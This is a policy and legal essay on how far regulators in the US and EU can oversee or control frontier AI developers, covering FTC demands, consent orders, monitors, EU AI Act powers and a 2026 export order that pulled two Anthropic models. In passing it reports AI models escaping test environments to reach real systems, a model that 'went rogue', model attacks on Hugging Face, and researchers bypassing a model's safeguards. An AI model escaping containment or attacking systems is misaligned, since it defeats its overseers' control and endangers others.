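Defenders of the method can reply that the ten compulsory topics make it hard to leave out a whole category of risk, and that even a weak framework is public, so customers, journalists and legislators can compare it with a rival's. The alternative, a fixed technical standard written by people who know less than the companies, may be wrong from the start or soon out of date. There is some evidence that compulsory planning changes behaviour. Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared about 31,000 American manufacturing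 plants and found that toxic releases fell further where state law required plants to plan how to prevent pollution.

However, the plants Bennear studied could count their releases every year, and so could outsiders. A developer with a poor plan for preventing a catastrophe may look as safe as one with a good plan until something goes wrong. The reply is therefore convincing on honesty and consistency, but it gives little assurance that a company sets itself a high enough standard.

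New York legislators have considered stronger rules. The bill they passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). The final text has no such ban. A later bill, the New York State Senate's *S10456* (2026), would bring back part of the idea by having the state set minimum standards for companies' frameworks. Officials would have until 1 July 2028 to write them. Companies would still choose their own safeguards, but officials would decide how much catastrophic risk was unreasonable. The bill was in committee in June 2026.

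### What utility law says about managers

American telephone, gas and electricity companies have long faced much tighter rules than these. States often gave them local monopolies and had a public commission set their prices. To set a fair price, a commission has to examine the company's costs, so it ends up judging the managers' decisions.

The US Supreme Court considered how far that judgement may go in Southwestern Bell Telephone Co. v. Public Service Commission (1923). Missouri's commission had cut the company's telephone rates after disallowing, in its calculation of costs, more than half of what Southwestern Bell paid its parent, AT&T, for rented equipment and services. The Court overturned the rates as too low to give the owners a fair return. It also adopted an Illinois court's statement about such payments, that a commission "is not the financial manager of the corporation" and may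 not replace the directors' judgement with its own unless they have abused their discretion. The Court added that a state that regulates a company's rates does not gain an owner's general power to manage it. In Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership, Missouri had taken the right to set prices, while the owners kept the residual control rights.

Later courts kept the principle but let commissions question costs much more freely. In Western Distributing Co. v. Public Service Commission (1932), the Supreme Court let Kansas require a gas distributor to show that it was paying an affiliated company a reasonable price. In Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co. (1944), it told courts to judge a rate order by its overall result, so a company could no longer win merely by finding fault with one step in the calculation. In Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch (1989), it let Pennsylvania keep the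 costs of cancelled nuclear plants out of customers' bills even though the utilities had planned them prudently.

None of those rulings let officials run the company. If a utility pays its parent $10 million for services and the commission accepts only $4 million, the managers may still pay the other $6 million, but at the shareholders' expense. California's highest court went further in General Telephone Co. v. Public Utilities Commission (1983), when it upheld an order that changed how managers did their work by requiring a telephone company to buy certain equipment through competitive bidding. Today, roughly, a commission has no general power to manage, but a legislature can give it power over particular management decisions, including important ones.

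An AI company could not simply cite the 1923 case against a safety law, because the case was about property rights under state price-setting, and no American state sets the price of AI models. The case's distinction is still useful, because a regulator can make a company bear the consequences of a decision without making that decision for it.

### A rule that permits only one design

Suppose a legislature required every frontier developer to run one named filter, at one fixed setting, on every output from its models. Developers would have no discretion over that safeguard, so the rule counts as a command on the first of the five questions about government powers. The answers to the other four suggest oversight, because the rule covers one named matter, binds every developer, can be challenged in court and leaves the managers in their jobs. Similarly, people don't regard a city as running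 a building because its code sets exact requirements for fire doors, as building codes often do.

The result would change if the legislature wrote equally exact rules for training data, release dates, customers and spending. Each rule would be general and open to court review, but together they would leave the directors carrying out a plan that officials had written. The statisticians' standard allows for this by treating sufficiently tight regulation as control. Southwestern Bell offers little protection here, because it limits what a commission may do under a general mandate to regulate and has much less bearing on a legislature that spells out its demands one at a time.

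Even the filter rule could in practice burden only one company, if every other developer already used the filter and that company had to rebuild its product to add it.

### Withdrawal under Article 93

The Commission's strongest power over a model comes from Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may request risk-reducing measures only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal, though the general EU principle of proportionality would still limit the Commission. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, consolidated on 27 July 2026, marks no changes from that summer's amendments.

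A provider that ignores a request, intentionally or through negligence, faces the same fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes such requests as a way to enforce providers' obligations, and gives providers the procedural rights in an existing EU regulation on product checks. These rights include a statement of the grounds and, except in urgent cases, at least ten working days to respond.

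A withdrawal restricts the company more than it directs it, and the provider can keep selling the model outside the EU. The Commission acts against one company on a core decision, which is a reason for concern, but the law it applies binds every provider. The EU's courts can review the Commission's decision and cancel or reduce the fine. The Commission has no power over who runs the company. Based on these answers, a single withdrawal is oversight, though a severe form that includes a veto. A recall may also be incomplete, since a company cannot retrieve copies of its model that people have already downloaded.

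The power to request risk-reducing measures could intrude further into management than the power to request a model's withdrawal, because the Commission might ask for a particular safeguard. Article 93 offers a way around this by letting the Commission's AI Office first open a "structured dialogue", in which a provider of a model with systemic risk can propose its own measures. The Commission can then make those measures binding and close the matter. The company drafts the remedy knowing that the Commission could request a withdrawal if it finds the draft too weak. The Commission would be choosing the design itself if it regularly rejected drafts until they contained the one it preferred.

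## Investigation: the power to find out, and what settlements can add

To enforce rules on AI companies, officials need facts that often only the company has, such as what its tests found or how an agent escaped a test environment. Investigative powers let officials demand those facts but not decide what the company trains or releases. But many investigations end in a settlement, which can place extensive requirements on how the company is managed.

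### How a civil investigative demand works

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. An AI company that advertised a model as secure while hiding evidence to the contrary might well break this law. The FTC would have a harder case against a company that built a dangerous model but was candid about the danger, because the agency has no general mandate over AI safety.

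The agency's usual tool is the civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena.

1. The commissioners authorize an investigation by resolution, and one of them signs the demand. It must describe the conduct under investigation and name the law that the conduct may have broken.
2. The demand can require documents, written answers, reports and testimony under oath.
3. The company's lawyers meet FTC staff to negotiate the scope and the deadlines.
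4. If they cannot agree, the company can petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it. The petition is public, so a company that wants to keep an investigation quiet has a reason not to file one.
5. If the company still refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The company risks punishment for contempt only if it then disobeys the court.

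Companies rarely win when they challenge an agency's demand for information in court. The leading case is United States v. Morton Salt Co. (1950), in which the FTC had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices and later demanded reports on how they were complying. The Supreme Court upheld the demand, comparing the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on suspicion that the law is being broken, "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not". A court will enforce a demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. In FTC v. Texaco (1977), a federal appeals court added that the burden of complying is a defence only if it would unduly disrupt or seriously hinder the company's normal operations, which a company as rich as Anthropic would struggle to show.

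Arguing that the agency had an improper motive is a more promising defence. In August 2025, a federal judge in Washington provisionally blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, as probable retaliation for its reporting. Anthropic could try a similar argument, since another judge has found that the Pentagon illegally retaliated against it. But it would need evidence about the FTC's own motives.

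### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. The confirmation came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

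On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Their legal basis is the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC wants the marketing materials because, to prove deception, it has to compare what a company told its customers with what it knew. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

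On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded that its executives testify. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned those investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The warning is correct about how far an FTC case could reach if the agency won or the company settled. It is not a forecast, though, because lawyers who draft a share prospectus have good reason to list bad outcomes.

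Anthropic's filing also warns of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Curi thinks the testimony demands appear to confirm this warning. The evidence is thin so far. OpenAI received the same kind of document demand on the same day, and an FTC spokesperson told Curi that people at other, unnamed AI companies had also received demands to testify.

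A better reason for concern is that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which in October announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix safety incidents immediately. Ferguson has also endorsed the view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. The FTC cannot enforce that view through a demand for documents, but the executives who answer the demand know that he holds it.

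### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has held similar powers over AI models since 2 August 2026, and some of them are more technical than the FTC's. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documents a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). Before the Commission sends a request, its AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider.

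Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself if the documents are not enough or if the act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The detailed procedure took effect on 10 August, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes that it also covers the protection of confidential information. The law firm CMS described an earlier draft that would have let the Commission require access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to the servers that run the model.

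Access to weights is sensitive because anyone who copies them can run the model. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next frontier model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft of weights and other intellectual property, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). Even an official who only inspects a model can therefore create a risk that the company has to manage.

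The FTC needs a judge before it can punish a refusal, whereas the Commission can itself fine a provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information. The provider must then challenge the fine in court. This gives European companies a stronger reason to cooperate early.

In October, the Commission sent both companies requests for information about the attack on Hugging Face and similar attacks by Anthropic's models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening an investigation would not settle whether either company broke the law. A provider gets access to the file and can respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

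It is uncertain whether the act covers the incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and lawyers were already contesting the act's reach in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. One way to reconcile the two articles is to read them as requiring a company to assess the risks of developing any model it eventually sells. That reading would help the Commission with a model that later went on sale, but much less with an experimental model that was never released.

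### Whether an inquiry changes decisions anyway

If FTC staff read every safety record at OpenAI and concluded that the company should cancel its next model, they still could not cancel it themselves. The agency would have to bring a case, prove that the company broke the law, and obtain an order that fits the violation. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an investigation gives officials better information but leaves the right to decide with the company.

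Critics of this view argue that investigations change companies' decisions even when regulators issue no order. Answering a 50-page demand takes time from lawyers, engineers and executives. Documents the company hands over can turn up later in a lawsuit, so a safety investigation may discourage staff from writing down frank warnings. The company may also fear the outcome. Suppose it expects a release to earn $300 million and sees a 5% chance that the release will lead to an order costing it $2 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, so it goes ahead. If an investigation raises that chance to 20%, the expected loss becomes $400 million, and the company cancels the release without any official telling it to.

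In 2013, the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an inquiry into banks and payment processors that served fraudulent merchants, and issued more than 50 subpoenas. A 2014 staff report by the House Oversight Committee concluded that banks had responded by also dropping lawful businesses, especially payday lenders. The committee's majority opposed the programme, so its account is partisan, but the mechanism is plausible because a bank earns little from any one small customer and could lose a great deal in a federal case. An AI company's core decisions also include which customers to refuse.

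Defenders of investigations can reply that all law enforcement works through fear of the outcome. A company that cancels a release because it would probably be illegal is obeying the law, and it could choose to reduce the risk in other ways, such as adding a safeguard, changing its advertising, delaying the release or fighting the case. This reply is convincing as long as the company fears breaking a legal standard that a court will apply. It is weaker when investigators signal that they dislike something lawful, as the banks apparently believed had happened, or when the standard is as broad as "unfair".

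There is no good evidence so far that the 2026 inquiries have changed a release. Anthropic has suspended some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, according to Almazora. But it did so after four of its models had broken out of test environments and reached real computer systems, which would be reason enough without pressure from regulators. Outsiders will rarely be able to tell whether a company acted from fear of regulators or from its own caution.

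### Consent orders

Most companies that face a strong FTC case settle. In a consent order, the company accepts binding duties, usually without admitting that it broke the law, and the agency drops the case. FTC administrative orders normally last 20 years. Each violation can carry a penalty of more than $50,000, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation.

Facebook's 2019 privacy order shows how much such an order can contain. The company had accepted an earlier order in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order. The new 20-year order left Facebook's managers to decide what to launch but changed who supervised them. It required a privacy review of every new or modified product before launch, regular personal certifications by Mark Zuckerberg, and an independent privacy committee on the board, whose members Zuckerberg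 could not dismiss on his own authority.

In May 2023, the FTC proposed going further by barring Facebook's parent, Meta, from launching any new or modified product until an outside assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied with the order. Meta fought the proposal. Such a term would give the assessor a temporary veto over every such launch, including launches of products that nobody had thought of when the company first settled.

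A settlement can also go beyond what the agency could have won at trial. The Supreme Court accepted this in Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland (1986), reasoning that a consent decree gets much of its force from the parties' agreement. Companies that refuse to settle sometimes do better. In LabMD v. FTC (2018), a medical laboratory persuaded a federal appeals court to throw out an order requiring it to make its data security "reasonable". The court objected that the order set no clear standard, so judges would have to work out the details in repeated hearings. It wrote that the FTC would in effect become the company's chief executive and the court its operating officer. An order that told an AI company to make its models "reasonably safe" would have the same flaw, but a company that had agreed to such an order would have given up most of its chance to challenge it.

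OpenAI's commitments to the states over its restructuring were also negotiated. Its October 2025 commitments to Delaware required directors of OpenAI Group to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. The terms limit the reasons on which directors may act but do not specify which models to release, and an outsider would find a breach hard to detect.

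### Monitors

A monitor is an outsider who checks whether a company is keeping to a settlement or a court order. The Justice Department's main guidance on monitors is a 2008 memorandum by Craig Morford, then acting deputy attorney general. It describes a monitor as an independent third party who works for neither the company nor the government. The monitor assesses the company's compliance programme and recommends changes, but the managers remain responsible for designing and running the programme. The company may reject a recommendation, but prosecutors learn of the refusal and may count it against the company when they decide whether it has kept the agreement.

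Apple challenged the scope of this role in court. In 2013, federal judge Denise Cote found that the company had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices, and she appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, to monitor its antitrust compliance for two years. Apple soon complained to the court that Bromwich had billed $138,432 for the first two weeks and was demanding interviews with its directors and most senior executives. It accused him of running a roving investigation.

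The appeals court let the monitorship continue in February 2014, but it relied on the government's narrow reading of Bromwich's powers. Bromwich could assess whether Apple's antitrust policies and training were well designed, and could request documents and interview people only on subjects relevant to that job. He had no authority to investigate whether Apple's staff were obeying the law, and he could never set a price, approve a contract or stop a product. The monitorship ended on schedule in 2015.

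A monitor at an AI company would have a harder job than Bromwich, who could judge antitrust training by reading the materials and talking to staff. The monitor would need technical experts and access to unreleased models to judge whether the company's safety tests are any good. The more access the monitor has, the more the company will worry about secrecy and cost, and the more likely a dispute like Apple's becomes.

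### Orders to delete a model

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its use of facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The settlement, finalized in May 2021, required Everalbum to delete those photos and any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. The FTC reasoned that a company should not keep the benefit of data it obtained unlawfully. Because Everalbum settled, no court decided whether the agency could impose this remedy on an unwilling company.

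Deletion is harsher than the withdrawal the Commission can request under Article 93, because a company can later return a withdrawn model to the market. Deletion could have far larger consequences for a frontier developer than it had for Everalbum. Removing the influence of particular data from a finished model is difficult, so an order about a small share of the training data might cover the whole model, and perhaps every product the developer had built from it.

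A deletion order would still leave the company to decide what to build next. It could train a replacement on lawful data, buy a licence or leave that line of business. The order is best understood as an extreme penalty for a past violation. It would become a means of control if officials could threaten it over almost any model and then bargain for changes they had no legal power to demand. Officials would be able to do this if courts came to regard much AI training data as unlawful.

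### Inspectors who stay

Some American regulators keep staff permanently inside the companies they supervise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. The plant must give them the same immediate access that regular employees have and may not warn staff that an inspector is coming. At the largest banks, teams of federal examiners work on site throughout the year and can see almost any record. But the bank's executives still make the loans, and the nuclear plant's licensed operators still run the reactor.

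Bank examiners have more influence than their formal role implies. They rate a bank's management, and a poor rating can block a merger or an expansion. Much of what they tell a bank is confidential by law, so neither shareholders nor the press can easily know when a bank has changed a decision to please its examiners.

Companies can also influence the inspectors who work inside them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. He found its examiners too deferential to the banks they worked in. Inspectors on site can also miss serious problems. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had resident inspectors while acid ate a football-sized cavity into the lid of its reactor. Workers discovered the cavity in 2002.

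Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company, without waiting for the rest of the industry. If officials did this job, they would learn of an escape from a test environment within hours, instead of reading about it months later in documents they had demanded. The table below applies the five questions about government powers to such inspectors and to the other measures in this section.

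| Measure | Limit or command? | Matters covered | Rule for all? | Refusal and review | Managers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand for information | Commands disclosure only | Facts relevant to a possible violation | No, one company at a time | Courts can review it, in Europe often after a fine | No say |
| Consent order | Often both | Listed duties, for 20 years or so | No | Heavy penalties, and the company has usually given up its appeal | Stay, but the order may change who supervises them |
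| Monitor | Neither, gives advice | Compliance with one order | No | The company may decline advice and defend its reasons | No say |
| Deletion order | Commands destruction, leaves the replacement open | Models built on unlawful data | No | Heavy penalties, with little review after a settlement | No say |
| Resident inspector | Neither, observes and reports | Almost anything on the site | Usually yes | Refusing access breaks the rules of the industry | No say in nuclear plants, but examiners rate bank managers |

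A consent order comes closest to operational control, especially one like the FTC's 2023 proposal for Meta, because it can cover future products and last for decades. Resident inspectors see the most but have the least formal power. If an agency also let them stop a training run, they could veto one of the company's core decisions and would know enough to do it well.

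## Permission: pre-release review and orders to withdraw a model

No American statute sets up a permit system for AI models, so developers do not normally need federal approval to release one. In June 2026, however, the government issued a legal order that forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for 18 days, and OpenAI, at officials' request, initially released its next model to only about 20 customers. In both cases, officials influenced core decisions about when a company released a model and to whom.

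### The voluntary review

Earlier in the year, the Commerce Department had signed agreements with frontier developers that let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release. The White House then drafted an executive order to extend the arrangement. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), President Trump called off the signing in May, about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had telephoned him that morning to relay an industry worry that voluntary review could become licensing.

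Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be, although its 90-day window before release would have been a real drawback in a fast-moving race. They warned that without an order, the government would still get access to new models, but through back channels and on terms that varied by case.

Trump signed a version with a shorter window on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, which the government published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a process with these steps:

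1. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. A public release could come later still.
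4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access.

Section 3(c) of the order says nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new AI models. Agencies therefore cannot cite section 3 as the source of a licensing power. This is narrower than a bar on licensing, which is how a White House official later described it. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department already had the power to require export licences. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

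### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos went only to selected partners for defensive security work, while Fable, the public version, had much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws it should have declined to look for.

What happened next is in dispute. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks's account that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its statement of 12 June. It wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of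 Representative Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether his department had first sought a voluntary fix, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide.

Lutnick's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It was an is-informed letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a specified export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but never one this broad. Anthropic needed a licence, "until further notice", to give any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model. News Times (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties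 if the company did not comply.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, though the letter did not require it to cut off Americans. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

In a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models,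 and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

The clearest change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked closely with the government while training it. The classifier stops the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and an older model answers the blocked request instead. Anthropic had already set its safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the new classifier blocks more of them during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic therefore made Fable less useful to paying customers in order to satisfy the government.

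Anthropic also made four commitments:

- It will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release.
- It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams to work on "shared government priorities" and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
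- It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic described these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Lutnick described a larger role for the government. In the letter of 26 June, he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but he did not explain what that meant for releases. When he lifted the controls, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks, according to DW. Fortune (2026) reported that he also announced on X that two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a phrase that could cover far more than one weakness in a safeguard.

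Neither side has published the full terms, so outsiders cannot tell which promises Anthropic volunteered and which the department demanded. None of the four published commitments gives officials the right to stop a release, but early access gives them time to object beforehand. Anthropic learned from the June order what an objection could lead to.

It is also unclear how much the withdrawal improved public safety. Anthropic tested other models, including small and older ones, on the single case in which Fable had demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, and all of them could do the same. If those tests are right, nobody lost this ability when Fable was withdrawn. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has not published an evaluation that contradicts it. The company also reported that the government's own testers at CAISI, after testing both the old and the new safeguards,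 agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

### OpenAI's staggered release

OpenAI had been showing the government its next model, GPT-5.6, since before Anthropic's shutdown. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked the company to release it first to a small set of government-approved partners. Officials had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 24 June, Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

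The limited release began on 26 June, the same day as Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. About 20 partners got access, and Altman told staff that the government was approving it "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's public wording was milder, and described telling the government who the partners were rather than asking it to approve them. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the company was starting this way at the government's request, with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

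OpenAI wrote that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems. It had agreed to the arrangement because it believed this was the best route to a wide release within weeks. The Information reported that Altman gave staff the same reason. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

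CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official disputed that the administration had given permission: "No such permission is required or granted." On this account, companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

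About a week later, Jeffrey Kessler, who controls export licences as head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave Congress a different impression. A congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order, according to S&P Global (2026).

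### Rules that companies cannot read

The White House said it finished the voluntary framework on 1 August. Three days later it went over the text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies but refused to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

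The framework excludes open models, which developers publish for anyone to download, even though nobody can reverse their release. Officials may have reasoned that a voluntary review suits companies that control access to their models.

People in the industry told Semafor that companies the White House did not brief may stay out of the review because they know too little about it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies. It sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In a motion filed that month, Protect Democracy (2026) argued that the executive branch had asserted "new, undisclosed authority" over frontier models. By 13 October the White House had still not released the framework.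 Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists as unknown whether the framework bars companies from sharing models with other governments.

The secrecy is partly defensible, because tests of hacking ability may have to stay classified. A published test would help developers train their models to pass it and might show attackers what to look for. That is a reason to withhold the test questions, but not to stop companies from reading which models are covered, how long a review takes or how to contest a result.

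### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Lutnick's first letter rested on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that he feared such diversion, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but he did not tell Anthropic what facts his concern was based on.

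Both grounds require an export. Under American law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's home country, even inside the United States. Anthropic would therefore probably need a licence to give a foreign engineer the weights of a controlled model. Customers, however, send questions over the internet and get answers without ever receiving the weights.

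BIS had consistently treated this kind of remote use as outside export law. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised that giving foreigners access to software on an American company's servers is not an export if they do not receive the technology or source code. In January, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

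Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply that remote access does pass on some of the technology, a little with each answer, through distillation. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. The essay finds this argument weak because the law already deals with a similar case. Giving a foreigner inside the United States the runnable version of a program does not count as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

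Rozenshtein, who thought the government's legal position plausible overall, argued that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking dangerous answers. But to justify blocking all answers to all foreigners, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute.

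The order was also far broader than the risk Lutnick cited. The military intelligence regulation names particular countries, while the letter applied equally to an intelligence officer in Beijing and a programmer in Toronto. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern, but call a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The four House members also objected that the statute on emerging technologies requires interagency consultation and public notice before such a control is imposed. Kessler told Congress that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

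No court has ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, a small American company, sued on 23 June because its Canadian developers had lost access to Fable 5, and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice by its lawyers. The department can therefore send another letter on the same legal theory.

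The Export Control Reform Act would also make a future challenge harder. It exempts the department from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn most federal agencies' decisions if they are arbitrary or poorly explained. A company could still argue that an order exceeds the department's powers or violates the Constitution, but not simply that the evidence was weak, which was Anthropic's main complaint.

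### How a veto becomes a command

The letter of 12 June was a veto in form, because it blocked one choice and left Anthropic to make another. It did not require the company to train a new classifier. Such a veto becomes a command when whoever holds it will lift it only for one particular change and the company cannot do without the model.

An example with invented figures shows how much pressure a block creates. If a block costs a company $20 million a day and a court has a 10% chance each day of lifting it, the expected wait is 1 ÷ 0.10, or 10 days, which costs $200 million on average. If officials offer to lift the block at once in return for some change, a company that only compares costs will accept any change that costs it less than $200 million. The same limit applies after a week of waiting, because the court's chance of acting is the same each day and the expected wait is still 10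 more days.

The ceiling depends on how good the company's way out is:

| What can end the block | Expected wait | Costliest condition worth accepting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A court, with a 10% chance each day | 10 days | $200 million |
| A slower court, with a 2% chance each day | 50 days | $1 billion |
| No court, but the block expires after 30 days | 30 days | $600 million |
| Only the officials | No limit | No such ceiling |

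In the last row, the company would give up anything short of the model's whole value before abandoning the release. Prompt review and fixed deadlines therefore limit what officials can extract, even if no company ever goes to court. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in film censorship in Freedman v. Maryland (1965), holding that censors who wanted to ban a film had to go to court quickly themselves rather than leave the cinema owner to sue and wait. Courts have not settled whether an AI model's answers have the same constitutional protection as films.

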